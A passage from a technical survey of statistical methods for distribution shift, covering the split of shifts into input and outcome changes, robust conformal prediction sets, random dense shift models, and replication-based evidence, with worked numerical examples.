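| Shared | Source | 0.163 |
| Shared | Target | 0.327 |
| Target | Target | 0.280 |

The change in outcomes adds 16 points, but the more favourable age mix takes away 8, so the overall increase of 8 points understates the effect of the change in outcomes. This calculation needs labelled target data, so it can diagnose a failure but not rule one out in advance.

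The division also depends on which variables the data contain. If lifestyle affects a disease but is missing from the records, a change in lifestyle looks like a change in the outcome's distribution given the inputs. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain why such changes dominate in tabular data. They expect these changes to be rarer in images, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) draws the same contrast and tests 7,650 shifts between places in three tabular datasets. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found that causal methods, which assume that the outcome's distribution given its direct causes stays the same, gave no practical advantage on many tabular datasets.

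The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in the outcome given the inputs are still the most common kind of shift, and robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. Performance depends more on the type of model and how its settings are chosen than on the uncertainty set or its radius. These results concern accuracy, so a robust method could still give a useful guarantee, but only if its uncertainty set contains the real shift. For tabular data, the evidence favours gathering information about target outcomes, from published totals or a small labelled sample, over collecting more input averages.

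Liu and colleagues also show where to look for those outcomes. They fit one model to each place, using the inputs the two places share, then use a small decision tree to find where the two models disagree most. Between California and Puerto Rico, the largest disagreement was over college-educated people in business and educational jobs. An analyst could collect new labels from that group first.

### Treating the two kinds of change separately

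Unlabelled target cases show only how the inputs change, so Ai and Ren train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, use it to estimate the input ratio, and reweight the source cases by that ratio. They then allow the outcome distribution at each input to shift by a divergence of at most ρ.

They use this to build conformal prediction sets. Suppose such a set contains the true outcome for a share β of the reweighted source cases. With the chi-square divergence, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the first section shows that the share in the target is at least β − √(ρβ(1 − β)). To guarantee 90% coverage when the radius ρ is 0.04, the analyst needs β of about 0.945. If she wrongly assumed a radius of 0.01, she would choose 0.926, and coverage could fall to 87.4%. That is still better than making no allowance, in which case coverage could fall to 84%.

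Ai and Ren's main simulation had 50 inputs and measured shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the target average of log w. The chance of an unusually large deviation in the outcome rose from 6% to 10%, a divergence of about 0.01. In the hardest setting, two inputs also moved by 0.8 standard deviations each, which adds 0.64. To guarantee 90% coverage, the separate treatment needs sets that contain 93.7% of reweighted source outcomes. Using a ball of radius 0.65 around the joint distribution instead raises the requirement to 99.994%. With 1,000 cases for calibration, the joint method often returned infinitely long intervals. The separate treatment covered close to 90% at the correct radius, while reweighting alone covered less than the 90% target.

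*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) similarly trains models with one constraint on changes in inputs and another on changes in outcomes, though it does not aim to prove new bounds.

The same distinction applies to language models. Long and colleagues, who tested their methods on multiple-choice questions among other tasks, consider a language model calibrated on one distribution of prompts and evaluated on another. Their guarantee assumes a limit on the distance between the two. An operator may also know the mix of topics, which determines how much each topic counts towards the overall error rate but not the error rate within each topic. Suppose a model gets 5% of coding prompts and 20% of medical prompts wrong in a test, and 60% of users' prompts are about coding and the rest about medicine. The overall error rate is 11% if the rates within each topic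 stay the same. If users ask harder questions and each rate may double, the overall rate could reach 22%.

### Many small random shifts

A worst-case bound assumes that every part of the shift pushes the loss upwards. In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) instead consider shifts that arise from many small, unrelated causes. Their model divides the possible cases into m equally likely pieces, multiplies the probability of each by an independent random weight with mean 1 and variance V, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Both the inputs and the outcome given the inputs can change. For large m, the change in any variable's average is approximately normal, with a standard deviation equal to δ = √(V/m) times the variable's own.

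The chi-square divergence of such a shift is about V, and a ball of that radius allows a change of √V standard deviations. The typical random change is smaller by a factor of √m, because most of the small changes cancel. With V = 0.36 and m = 100, the diagnostic model's error rate would typically move by 0.024, compared with 0.24 in the worst case. But random shifts cannot represent a systematic difference between two populations. Under the random-shift model, the second hospital's age mix would be practically impossible, because a fall in the older share from 0.5 to 0.2 is ten standard deviations.

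An analyst can check part of the model using variables that she observes in both the source and target data. For each variable, she divides the difference between the two averages by its sampling error, then plots the results against the quantiles of a normal distribution. Without a shift, the points lie near a line of slope 1, and random shifts make the line steeper. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, found roughly straight, steeper lines when they compared daily sales of 50 items between stores. With 10,000 cases in each dataset, a slope of 3 would mean δ = 0.04, so averages typically move by 4% of a standard deviation. Known averages can serve the same purpose, as *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) explains. The analyst must still assume that what she learns from these variables also applies to an unobserved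 outcome.

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested that step on two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, with a total of 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the second site's result from the first site's data and the second site's participant characteristics. Even after they adjusted for those characteristics, their 95% intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time. But the unexplained part of the shift was usually no larger than the shift in the characteristics when both were measured in standard deviations.

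They turned this into an interval centred on the adjusted estimate. Its half-width is the typical standardised difference in characteristics times the standard deviation of the part of the outcome measure that the characteristics do not explain. If these are 0.1 and 2, the interval extends 0.2 on either side. The interval reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals based on a divergence also did, but they were much wider, even though the researchers had used data to set the radius. This is the most direct evidence here for judging hidden shifts by measured ones. However, it comes from laboratories that were trying to do the same thing, and Jin and colleagues warn that it may not carry over when, for example, one study recruits students and the next only middle-aged people.

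The random model can also guide how much weight to give a target average relative to source data. A source average over n cases estimates the target's average with an error variance proportional to 1/n + δ², while an average over k target cases has an error variance proportional to 1/k. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.04 and k = 400, the best combination gives the target figure a weight of 0.40. Zhang and Rothenhäusler use this trade-off to update a prediction model when only subgroup averages are available from the target. Reweighting the source so that it exactly matches those averages corresponds to a full step, and they prove that under the random model a step of the best length does at least as well. The update does not protect against an unusually bad shift.

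*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the random model to changes over time, with each period's weights depending on those of earlier periods, and calls its central assumption strong. Many real shifts probably have both a systematic part, such as a hospital's younger patients, and a random part, such as slightly different habits in each of its departments. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) develops inference for shifts with both parts.
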